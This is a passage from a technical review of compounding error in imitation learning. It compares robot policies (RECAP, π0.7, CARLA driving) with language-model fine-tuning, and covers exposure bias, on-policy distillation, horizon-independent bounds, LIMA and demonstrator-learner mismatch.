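Other groups have had mixed results. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) tried a RECAP-style method on a chess-playing robot and found no improvement over behavior cloning larger than the test noise. Adding only the successful attempts to the demonstrations gave no lasting gain, nor did about 1,000 coached attempts. A large value function had memorized its training episodes, which made its labels uninformative.

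*SimPT* (2026) identifies the same weakness in RECAP, which trains its value function on a set of attempts and then uses it to label those attempts. The labels may therefore reflect memorized outcomes rather than the quality of each action. Amin and colleagues had tried to limit this problem by also training the value function on web data. A version with refined labels did better than standard RECAP at plugging in an Ethernet cable with a real robot. The two results plausibly mean that practice helps only if the system can reliably identify good actions.

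Another weakness is assuming that human corrections are always good. *ROVE* (2026) notes that HG-DAgger and RECAP both make this assumption about takeovers. Amin and colleagues say it is reasonable if experts always correct well, but concede that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality.

Researchers also disagree about how to collect failures. Hu and colleagues advise against staging them, because staged failures may not resemble the policy's real mistakes. *RePO-VLA* (2026) deliberately causes slips and moves objects out of place, because severe failures are less common in ordinary attempts. It compared its method with RECAP using equal amounts of recovery data, but did not establish that either was better.

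### Learning from labeled imperfect data

Physical Intelligence's next model, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), uses simpler labels. Each training episode has up to three kinds: its length in time steps, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in a given part. The length comes from the recording, and people supply the other two. In use, the model is asked for top quality, no mistakes and a speed near the fast end of the training data.

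The labels address the averaging problem from the bottle example. If some operators fold a shirt slowly and others quickly, a policy trained without labels has to fit both speeds in the same situation. A speed label distinguishes them, much as a navigation command indicated which way the driver meant to turn in behavior-cloned driving. Failed and clumsy episodes can then stay in the training data. They cover more of the situations a robot may get into, and the robot can learn from them without imitating them when it is given a label for good performance.

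Ai and colleagues tested this most directly on laundry. They ranked human demonstrations by speed and quality, then trained separate models on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of them, with and without labels. With labels, performance kept improving as the data grew, even though its average quality fell, but without them, adding the poorer demonstrations could make the model worse. The poorer demonstrations therefore contained useful information, but the model needed the labels to benefit from it. All the data came from people, so neither rewards nor robot practice can explain the difference.

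π0.7, a single general model with no extra training for individual tasks, performed about as well as the separate π∗0.6 specialists on the espresso, box and laundry tasks. It had higher throughput on boxes and varied laundry. Removing either the labels or the data from robots' own attempts made it worse on all of these tasks.

π0.7's training data included attempts that the π∗0.6 specialists had made during their own RL training, so π0.7 could learn what they had discovered through practice by copying them. The result therefore doesn't show that labels can replace RL. The test without robot attempts removed good and bad attempts together, so it doesn't show whether the failures were useful. π0.7 also differed from the specialists in other ways, including a memory of recent camera images.

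### Folding shirts on an unfamiliar robot

Ai and colleagues also had π0.7 fold shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, which are larger and heavier than the arms used to collect most of its folding data. The training set contained no laundry folding on the UR5e. The model succeeded in 80% of attempts, with help from a second model that generated images of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. Operators of the smaller robots often tilted the gripper to pick up cloth, but π0.7 approached from straight above on the UR5e, which suited the larger arms better.

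Ten experienced operators succeeded in 80.6% of their attempts on the same robot. They averaged 375 hours of remote-control experience but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e, and each made three attempts without practicing first. The result therefore compares the model with skilled people on an unfamiliar machine, who might well improve with practice. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the quality labels, because the model had the generated images and a large, varied data set as well.

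Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks, but only 60–80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. They also find it hard to say which tasks are truly new, because a data set this large may contain related skills under another label or as part of another task. They compare this to the difficulty of judging what is new to a large language model.

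## The view that fine-tuning on human answers inherits the robot's problem

By the hundredth token of an answer, a language model fine-tuned on human answers is continuing text that no human wrote, much as a self-driving car trained to imitate human drivers can drift into a position that none of them were in. People who hold this view expect the model's errors to compound as they do in robotics, and conclude that it also needs to train on text it wrote itself.

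### Exposure bias

Language researchers call this form of covariate shift *exposure bias*, because training exposes the model only to correct text. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues warned that early mistakes "can be quickly amplified" once they become part of the model's input.

Their remedy, *scheduled sampling*, randomly gives the model either the correct previous token or one it generated itself before each prediction in training. The chance of getting the correct token starts high and falls as training continues. In image captioning, this raised a score for overlap with human captions from 89.5 to 92.1, and Bengio and colleagues won a 2015 captioning contest with it. A model that always trained on its own tokens scored only 49.7. Using random tokens instead of the model's own gave 90.9, so about half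 of the gain may have had little to do with training on the model's own mistakes.

Scheduled sampling also lacks an important part of DAgger, an expert who says how to continue from the learner's own output. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) explains that the training target remains the next token of the original text, even when the model's own token has replaced the correct one before it. Suppose the human caption is "a brown dog runs" and the model writes "a dog". The next target is still "dog", so the model learns to write "a dog dog".

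Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it scores the answer the model wrote. Researchers proposed it as a remedy for exposure bias as early as 2016, before chatbots used RLHF. RLHF may improve on SFT because the model trains on its own outputs and learns which of its habits lead to bad answers. But RLHF also replaces demonstrations with comparisons, and people can often recognize a better answer than they could write. An improvement over SFT therefore doesn't show how much training on the model's own text contributed.

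### Measuring the drift

Arora, El Asri and colleagues made the formal case for this view in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022). They applied the quadratic bound to text generation, then had a small version of GPT-2 continue 20,000 Wikipedia excerpts, extending each from 50 tokens to at most 512. They used a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia in place of a human expert.

The total error grew nearly quadratically with the length of the text. When the model always chose the most likely token, the total was 61% higher than it would have been without compounding, and the text often fell into loops. In one example, the model kept repeating a sentence about a naval blockade. Random sampling reduced the excess to 39%, and sampling with more randomness reduced it to 25%. The usual test of a language model, its prediction error on human text, correlated only weakly (0.40) with its error per token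 on its own text, a weakness shared by open-loop tests of driving.

However, an excess of 61% is far below the worst case. Over about 460 generated tokens, the quadratic bound allows total error about 460 times as high as it would be without compounding, while Arora and colleagues measured 1.6 times. They also used a small language model in place of a human expert, and it may not predict well how a person would continue a text that keeps repeating itself.

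He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, had come to nearly the opposite conclusion. They had a model trained on Wikipedia continue either human text or its own. If exposure bias were serious, human text should have led to much better continuations, especially after long passages. But standard scores for quality and diversity differed by less than 1% for passages of 20 to 60 tokens. The difference was still only about 1–2% on a test that also measured how well the next word fitted the passage. Even after human text with its words shuffled, the model soon wrote fairly good sentences again, which the researchers called *self-recovery*.

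The two results conflict less than they seem to, because He and colleagues used random sampling, which produced less drift in the later study, and mostly tested shorter passages. Both studies used small models that hadn't been trained as assistants and measured how closely the text resembled human writing. A fluent continuation of a false statement can score well on such a test. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether a model that makes a wrong step in a calculation will go back and fix it.

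### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known version of the argument that errors compound. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

LeCun concluded that language models of this kind "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The same formula applies to the learner in the worked example that never returns to the expert's path. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens if e is 1%, and about every 700 if e is 0.1%.

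The algebra is correct, but Miranda points out that it assumes the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model never repairs them. LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview that independence is "a very strong assumption" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). A slide from a September 2025 seminar stated the assumption next to the formula, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, but the conclusion had not changed.

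Independence matters because real errors probably cluster in hard questions. Suppose nine answers in ten contain no errors, and each token in the tenth has a 1% chance of being wrong. The average error rate is 0.1%, and about 90% of 1,000-token answers are entirely correct. If the same errors were spread evenly over all answers, only 37% would be entirely correct.

The ability to correct mistakes matters even more. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each token and, once it has, a 1% chance at each token of correcting the mistake. It then takes about 100 tokens on average to recover.

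| Length of answer | On track at the end, if it never repairs errors | On track at the end, if it repairs them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 90% | 94% |
| 1,000 tokens | 37% | 91% |
| 10,000 tokens | Less than 0.01% | 91% |

With repair, the chance of ending on track levels off instead of falling toward zero. Miranda proposes fitting both models to real success rates at different lengths, measured with software that checks each step of a mathematical proof.

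The result also depends on which mistakes e counts. If e counts every wrong token, the formula gives the chance of an answer with no wrong tokens, which is a stricter standard than most tasks require. If e counts only mistakes that the model can't correct later in the answer, it may be tiny, because a model can usually write that its last step was wrong and try again. For example, a model that solves 70% of problems with solutions of 10,000 tokens makes an uncorrectable mistake only about once in 28,000 tokens.

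Drift can't fully explain why models state falsehoods, though LeCun also uses the formula to explain this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* explains such errors without relying on the fact that models predict one token after another. The paper includes a test in which DeepSeek-V3 had to give only the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, though the answer is 1. Such an answer is too short for errors to build up. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, adds that text can be unlike the training data without being incoherent or false.

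The weaker claim that models need to learn how to recover from mistakes is more plausible. People usually delete their mistakes before they publish, so polished answers contain few examples of someone noticing an error and fixing it, just as the skilled drone pilots' recordings contained no hard turns away from a tree trunk. Sun and van der Schaar note that models can learn to reflect on their own work through reinforcement learning but still cannot always correct themselves. A roboticist would expect models that recover well to do so mainly because they have practiced on their own attempts.

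### Mistaking its own words for an expert's

A model can also go wrong by continuing its own text, even if it predicts the expert perfectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) showed how this happens when the expert has information the model lacks.

Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model that learns from recordings of the expert's choices and their results, without being told where the prize was, correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and that the box the expert opens always contains the prize. When the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random. Because it treats this guess as if it were the choice of someone who knew the answer, it predicts with certainty that it will win, when the true chance is one half.

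In a longer task, this mistake can outweigh evidence to the contrary. Ortega and colleagues also considered a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model, which doesn't know the best arm, pulls arm 3 at random and wins nothing. If it treats the pull as the expert's, its belief that arm 3 is the best becomes

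(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.15 / 0.45 = 33%.

It started at 20%, so losing has made the model *more* confident in arm 3. The correct calculation leaves out the factors 0.6 and 0.1, because the model's own random choice is not evidence about the machine:

0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) = 7.7%.

The model got stuck on a wrong arm in two of three simulated runs of 20 pulls when it treated its own choices as the expert's. It found the best arm in all three runs that used the correct calculation.

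For a language model, the hidden information is whatever the human writer knew that the prompt leaves out. A doctor who writes that a fracture is on the left has usually looked at the X-ray. A model without the X-ray may guess "left" and then continue as though someone had checked. Neither more demonstrations of the same kind nor a larger network removes this error. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, by Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, applies the same argument to AI assistants.

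Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the prompt and later observations reveal most of what the expert knew. When much of it stays hidden, the remedy resembles DAgger, with labels from an expert who has the hidden information. From those labels, the learner learns not to treat its own earlier choices as evidence of what the expert knew. Recordings of the expert are generally not enough on their own, unless developers add assumptions about what the expert knew.

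### On-policy distillation

A person could hardly play the expert's part in DAgger for a language model, but a stronger model can do something similar cheaply. In *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes an answer, and a teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to write each of the student's tokens, given the text before it. Agarwal and colleagues studied this kind of training in 2023 and compared several ways of scoring the student. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from an AI company, built on that work and names DAgger as an inspiration. The company uses the *reverse KL* as its objective:

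minimize E[log π_student(token | text so far) − log π_teacher(token | text so far)],

where the average is over text that the student writes. If the student gave a token probability 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the penalty is log(0.5/0.01), or about 3.9. If the teacher gives it 0.6, the student gets a small reward of about 0.18. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one score for a whole answer, whereas here every token has its own.

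SFT on a teacher's answers minimizes the *forward KL* instead, with the two models' roles reversed and the average taken over the teacher's text. As *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) explains, forward KL pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write, while reverse KL lets a weaker student concentrate on the part it can imitate well. In the bottle example, a student that always passed on the left would have an infinite forward KL, because the teacher passes on the right half the time and the student never does. Its reverse KL would be only log 2, or about 0.69.

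Unlike DAgger's expert, the teacher grades the student's choice instead of naming a better one. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student answered a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as if it were pure arithmetic. The teacher penalized the tokens that began the mistaken approach, but not the wrong final answer, which was easy to predict from the text before it. The student can therefore learn to avoid such mistakes, but it gets little help recovering from them unless the teacher would have recovered from the same point.

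The Qwen3 team, which develops a family of open language models, compared this method with reinforcement learning, starting both from a student model that had already trained on a teacher's answers. Thinking Machines Lab reproduces the team's results on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions.

| Training | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
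| SFT on a teacher's answers | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Thinking Machines Lab got a similar result with an eight-billion-parameter model. SFT on 400,000 prompts brought it to 60% on AIME'24, and on-policy distillation with about 77,000 prompts raised this to 70%. The company estimated that SFT alone would have needed about two million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computing, depending on whether the computing used to produce the teacher's answers is included. That estimate extends a trend line well beyond the data. The two methods also used different teachers, so the reduction in computing doesn't come only from training on the student's own text.

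A second experiment is closer to alignment. Training an assistant on a company's internal documents, mixed with ordinary chat data, lowered its score for following instructions from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation with the original assistant as the teacher then raised the score to 83%, and the model kept its new knowledge.

Training a model on text it wrote earlier is not enough to avoid this problem, though. When Thinking Machines Lab used SFT to train a model on a fixed set of its own answers, the model got worse at following instructions, possibly because the first updates changed it slightly and the answers no longer quite matched what it would write. On-policy distillation avoids this by collecting new answers from the model as it changes.

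According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, on-policy distillation had become a core technique by 2026, though it works only if the student and teacher reason in compatible ways. A blog post, *On Policy Distillation* (2026), describes a study that found token-by-token scoring surprisingly brittle on long answers, where compounding error should make the method most useful. Liu and colleagues also proved that, with a suitable algorithm, learning from text the teacher wrote can match the best theoretical guarantee for learning from the student's own text.

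## The view that text generation largely avoids the problem

The quadratic bound takes the learner's error rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues asked how large the errors can be after behavior cloning has trained on a given number of demonstrations. They found that, under certain conditions, a task with 10,000 steps needs no more demonstrations than one with 10 steps. People who hold the second view think this removes the main theoretical reason to expect compounding error in language models. They also argue that text is easier to imitate than movement in some ways, and that a model has already learned a lot before fine-tuning begins.

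### Counting runs instead of steps

Because the log loss adds up over the steps of a run, behavior cloning looks for the policy that makes the recorded runs as a whole most probable. This is *maximum likelihood* estimation. To measure how far the learner's distribution of runs, Q, is from the expert's, P, Foster and colleagues use the squared Hellinger distance:

h² = Σ (√Q(run) − √P(run))², summed over all possible runs.

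h² is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no run in common. If the expert always gives the same answer to a prompt and the learner gives that answer with probability 0.99, h² is about 0.01.

The proof is simplest for an expert who always acts the same way in the same state.

1. Let C be the natural logarithm of the number of policies the learner chooses among. If the expert's policy is one of them, the standard theory of maximum likelihood gives h² ≤ 2(C + log(1/δ))/n with probability at least 1 − δ. The horizon doesn't appear in this formula.
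2. Let ρ be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at least once in a run. Until the first disagreement both would be in the same states, so ρ is the same whichever of them is acting. It is at most 4h².
3. A run without any disagreement earns what the expert would have earned. Any other run loses at most R, the largest possible total reward, so the expected loss is at most Rρ.

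Together, these steps show that the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most 8R(C + log(1/δ))/n.

Suppose the learner chooses among a million policies and keeps one that matched the expert throughout 2,000 demonstrations. A policy that departs from the expert in more than 1% of runs has less than a 0.99^2000 chance of passing this test, or about two in a billion. Across a million candidates, the chance that any such policy passes is below 0.2%. This bound does not depend on the number of steps in a run.

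The quadratic bound is still correct. The clone in the earlier worked example, which errs on 0.1% of steps, leaves the expert's path in most 1,000-step runs, but training on demonstrations of that length would reveal its errors. Errors are easier to detect in longer runs, although each one also has more time to do harm.

The table shows how fast the loss shrinks, ignoring constants. C₁ is the complexity of choosing a policy for a single step.

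| Reward | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the run, at most R | RC/n | TRC₁/n |
| Up to 1 at every step, so R = T | TC/n | T²C₁/n |

Language models use the same parameters for every token, and a grader who marks an answer right or wrong gives one score for the whole run. These conditions match the top-left case, where the horizon has no effect.

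Even DAgger can't improve on these rates for every task with shared parameters. Foster and colleagues constructed a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, in which one wrong action loses the learner at most 1 if the expert then takes over. In the worst case, any learner still loses in proportion to T/n, even if it can ask the expert about every state it reaches. On other tasks, asking the expert helps a great deal, for example when the expert's first move is too intricate to copy but the correction afterwards is simple. Foster and colleagues expect asking to help often in practice, for reasons that depend on features of the task other than its length.

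They tested the theory by training networks to copy other networks of the same design, so the learner could always represent the expert. With horizons from 50 to 500 steps, a clone controlling a simulated walking figure did about equally well at every length, and one playing the Atari game Beamrider did slightly better on longer runs. In a simple car game, performance got slightly worse as the horizon grew.

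The result for text was less favorable. A small transformer, the type of network used in language models, had to complete strings of brackets so that every bracket was closed in the right order. With the number of demonstrations fixed, it failed more often on longer strings. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the more complex policy that longer strings need, which raises C. The size of the expert network's weights, a rough proxy for complexity, did grow with length. But ordinary writing may also become harder to imitate as it gets longer, in which case the horizon would matter after all.

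### When the guarantee weakens

The learner has to be able to represent the expert's policy. If it can't, the error from the poor fit can again grow with the horizon.

People also answer the same question in different ways, and an expert who varies is harder to copy. When each answer receives a single score, halving the loss then takes about four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many, though the number still doesn't depend on the answer's length. If every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the number of steps. In the worst case, this remains true even if the learner can query the expert during training. The number grows only linearly if no single action can change the expected total reward by more than a fixed amount.

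The complexity of the policy may not stay constant either. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) studied models that operate a computer by typing commands. Longer demonstrations expose such a model to a wider range of histories, which increases the complexity of what it has to learn and the amount of data it needs. This is consistent with the guarantee, because the complexity can't exceed the C of the full set of policies, but short demonstrations may be easier to learn from than the guarantee suggests. The paper cautions that its bound does not imply that training on longer demonstrations makes a model worse.

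Whether length matters also depends on how one measures error. The KL divergence between the expert's answers and the model's adds up over tokens. An average of 0.001 per token gives 0.1 for an answer of 100 tokens and 1 for an answer of 1,000. The expert's success rate can exceed the model's by at most √(KL/2), which is 22 percentage points for the short answer and 71 for the long one. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, proved that when the model cannot represent the expert exactly, the part of this divergence due to limited data unavoidably grows in proportion to length, even with shared parameters. Length does not amplify the part due to poor fit, although it can when error is measured by the Hellinger distance. Xu and colleagues prefer KL because more data can reduce the error from limited data but not the error from poor fit.

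A large KL divergence doesn't always mean bad answers, though. It can come from a few good answers that the model is very unlikely to write. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures *coverage*, which is good when few of the expert's answers are at least N times less likely to come from the model than from the expert. The best of roughly N attempts is then likely to be good. In a task that required reasoning about graphs, the KL divergence grew in proportion to length while coverage stayed the same. The paper also proves that, in general, maximum likelihood can keep coverage from getting worse with length if the model can represent the expert. Good coverage is a weaker kind of success, because someone still has to pick out the good attempt. But it may be enough for reinforcement learning, which can make good answers more frequent once the model writes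 them occasionally.

Chen and colleagues also found that the training method affects whether coverage depends on length. In a simplified language model, coverage did depend on length after a single pass over the data with stochastic gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks. Rescaling the updates removed this dependence.

### How tokens differ from motor commands

A language model can reproduce an expert's token exactly, but a robot can't exactly reproduce a joint angle, because angles are continuous. The robot's runs never quite match the expert's, so h² stays at its maximum of 2 however close they come, and the guarantee is useless. Simchowitz and colleagues showed that errors can grow exponentially in this setting. The walking figure's actions were also continuous, so the theory doesn't guarantee the good performance it showed on long runs.

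Appending a token also involves no unknown physics, at least until the model runs programs or browses the web. This rules out the confusion between two physical systems that Simchowitz and colleagues' proof depends on. But Foster and colleagues' guarantee doesn't need this advantage, because it holds in any environment as long as the demonstrations come from that same environment.

The third difference is pretraining. A robot policy trained from scratch on skilled demonstrations gets few examples of mistakes, but a language model is pretrained on a lot of flawed text, including forum threads in which people correct each other and sometimes themselves. It may therefore already be able to recover from an error, even if the fine-tuning examples contain none.

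The direct evidence for this is thin. In *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019), a model recovered from shuffled text and, to some extent, even from randomly chosen words. But it had trained on Wikipedia, where editors remove most mistakes, so it probably had not learned to recover from corrections in its training text. GPT-2 had trained on a wide range of web pages, and it still got stuck in loops when Arora and colleagues tested it. Foster and colleagues suspect that when language models do accumulate errors, the causes are their design, data or training, rather than the fundamental limit that LeCun saw in predicting one token at a time.

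### LIMA

The guarantee describes how the amount of data needed changes with length, but it doesn't explain why so little data can be enough. For a model with 65 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, a crude count puts C at about 720 billion. With 1,000 demonstrations, the bound on the loss is then in the billions, even if the reward can't exceed 1. Yet 1,000 demonstrations were enough to turn a model of this size into a capable assistant.

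In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens, without reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts were varied, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. People then compared the model's answers on 300 new prompts with those of leading assistants of April 2023.

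| Compared with | LIMA's answer judged equal or better |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% |
| Claude | 46% |
| Bard | 58% |
| DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF | 65% |

Zhou and colleagues explain this with the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, the idea that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. If this is right, SFT selects a behavior the model already has, which takes far less information than learning one from scratch.

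Conversations provided a test of covariate shift. All 1,000 fine-tuning examples consisted of one prompt and one answer, so in a longer conversation the model had to build on its own earlier replies, which it had never done in training. In six of ten conversations, it stopped following the user's requests within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 example dialogues and trained again, and failed replies fell from 15 of 42 to 1 of 46. None of the added dialogues came from the model's own conversations, so the improvement required no on-policy data and no expert to label mistakes. Robots have rarely improved so much from so few examples, though ten conversations are a small sample.

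A smaller model did not improve when given up to 16 times as much training data of the same kind, but more varied prompts and better answers both raised its scores. Robots also gained more from new places and objects than from more demonstrations in the same setting.

As LIMA's training continued, its prediction error on held-out human answers rose, which is normally a sign of overfitting, but the quality of its own answers improved. Zhou and colleagues therefore had to choose the final version by reading its answers. The rising error fits the theory badly, because the proof of the guarantee shows that the learner's distribution of answers comes close to the expert's, which should lower the held-out error. LIMA's success supports the conclusion that a few demonstrations can be enough, but probably for a different reason than the one in the proof.

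### Does fine-tuning only select?

Human preferences may have favored LIMA because people can like an answer's style without checking whether it is right. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of an eight-billion-parameter model on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 grade-school math problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of new math problems, and the math version solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to these problems, it chose the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the math version less than 1% of the time.

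Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors mostly stopped declining after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew to several thousand. In math, coding and instruction following, accuracy rose roughly as a power law in the number of examples. They conclude that the hypothesis describes style well but is at best an oversimplification for reasoning.

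*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found a similar division. It defined superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain from changes to its output layer alone, the last stage before it chooses a token. These changes were enough to make answers safe and nontoxic, but the model still did worse than a fully aligned one on math and on questions that invite common misconceptions.

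These disputes depend partly on what "superficial" means. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) proposed measuring superficiality by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task using the pretrained model. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the model's parameters. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks need a very long program without the pretrained model but only a short one with it.

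By this measure, adapting a model can take very little information. Without adaptation, none of the three pretrained models scored above 30% on grade-school math. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much as a short paragraph of text, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. In Foster and colleagues' formula, the set of all programs of that length has a C of about 3,000 instead of 720 billion. More than 24,000 demonstrations would still be needed for the bound to guarantee anything, and the program is meant to produce correct answers, not to copy a particular writer. But the comparison suggests how pretraining could let imitation work with far fewer demonstrations.

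The highest scores required much larger programs. One three-billion-parameter model reached its best math score, 58.4%, only with a program of about six gigabytes. After its developers' full post-training, its best score rose to 82.8%, and a program of about a kilobyte was enough to get close to it. The rise is hard to explain if post-training only made existing abilities easier to reach. However, the post-training data included practice problems from the same math benchmark, which may account for part of both the higher score and the smaller program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues can also show only that a program of a given length is enough, because there is no general way to find the shortest one. A pretrained model may therefore have abilities that a short program could bring out, though no one has found that program yet.

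## The view that a mismatch between demonstrator and learner is what carries over

People who hold the third view think the main problem that robots and language models share is a mismatch between demonstrator and learner. In their account, copying fails mostly because the demonstrator knows more than the learner, can do things the learner can't, or makes mistakes, and the length of the task matters less. For example, a driver may brake for a pedestrian who is outside the view of the car's camera. The recording then pairs hard braking with what looks like a clear road, and a network that copies it cannot learn the reason.

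### Experts that know too much

PDM-Lite, a program often used as the demonstrator in CARLA, receives the exact position and speed of other road users, including those the learner's sensors can't pick up. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes it a worse teacher. They changed PDM-Lite to ignore pedestrians, vehicles and traffic lights outside the learner's camera view. They also made it more cautious where the learner would be uncertain. The modified program drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room for oncoming cars at junctions because the learner can't measure their speed precisely.

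The learner also had less information about the route than the expert, with a single target point ahead instead of a detailed path. If that point lay in the next lane, the learner often steered straight for it regardless of traffic. Nguyen and colleagues first removed a small component that added the target point after the network had done most of its scene processing. They then supplied three route points instead of one.

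The table gives driving scores out of 100, which combine the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions. Each row adds one change to the row above.

| Change | Longest6 v2 (routes of about 2 km) | Bench2Drive (routes of about 150 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Original expert | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Expert limited to what the learner can observe | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Network redesigned to use the target point earlier | 40.7 | 87.3 |
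| Three route points instead of one | 42.1 | 89.3 |

The second row is the best evidence for the third view. The network and the amount of data stayed the same, and the new expert drove about as well as the old one, so the gain must come from demonstrations that were easier to copy. The gain was much larger on the long routes, partly because the score multiplies penalties, so a small improvement per kilometer compounds. The third row is weaker evidence because the redesign gave the network no new information.

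With more data and more sensors, the final system scored 95.2 on Bench2Drive and 62 on Longest6 v2, against 96.8 and 73 for the expert. It completed 86.8% of the Bench2Drive routes without an infraction, compared with the expert's 96.6%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap largely to compounding errors and the inability to recover after leaving the route, which is the first view's explanation. They also leave open whether their approach works with human demonstrators, who can't easily drive as if they had not noticed a pedestrian that a programmer could hide from PDM-Lite.

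### When the learner cannot represent the expert

Foster and colleagues' guarantee breaks down if the learner can't represent the expert's policy. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, worked out how much this can cost. They compared the model that training produces with the best model the learner could have chosen, using the squared Hellinger distance h² from the expert:

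h²(trained model) ≤ C · h²(best available model) + error from limited data.

With the usual log loss, C grows at least in proportion to the number of tokens. If the best available model has an h² of 0.0001, training on 1,000-token answers can produce a model with an h² of around 0.1, ignoring constants, even with unlimited data.

This happens because the log loss adds up over tokens. Suppose model A matches the expert except on one answer in 10,000, where its loss exceeds the expert's by 1 at each of 1,000 tokens. Its average excess loss is 0.1 per answer. Model B is slightly wrong on every answer, with an average excess of 0.09. Training selects B, although A is almost indistinguishable from the expert. If the answers were ten times as long, A's average excess would be 1, and training would select even much worse models over A.

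Rohatgi and colleagues proved that an estimator from statistics can keep C constant, but it is impractical to compute. They also found a more robust version of the log loss for which C grows roughly in proportion to length. No objective that adds up a separate loss for each token can do better, including those that on-policy methods use. They showed, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no efficient algorithm can keep C constant for a simplified class of language models. In this theory, length makes the harm from a mismatch worse, so the two explanations are compatible.

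However, a large h², like a large KL divergence, doesn't always mean bad answers. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) compared the language model DeepSeek-R1-0528 with a much smaller student trained on its answers. On two years of AIME problems, answer lengths alone showed that the two models' distributions were at least 30 percentage points apart in total variation, which runs from 0 to 100%, yet their accuracy differed by only 5.5 points. A student that needs more trial and error than its teacher may write very different text and still get the right answer.

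### A mismatch can hurt even when length doesn't matter

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether on-policy distillation has any advantage when the student can represent the teacher. They trained a starting model with RL until it was good at a task, and used the result as the teacher. The student was a fresh copy of the starting model. It could represent the teacher because the two were the same network with different parameters.

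| Task | Starting model | Mismatched source of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown, combining given numbers to reach a target | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Reference solutions |
| GSM8K, grade-school math | A small Llama 3.2 model with extra training on reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far larger model |
| DeepScaleR, harder math | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Not tested |

On all three tasks, SFT on the RL-trained teacher's answers performed as well as the teacher, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. SFT on the mismatched demonstrations did much worse, even though DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp solves over 95% of GSM8K problems. It also harmed other abilities more. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by more than 2 points with the mismatched GSM8K teacher and by at most 0.5 with the matched one.

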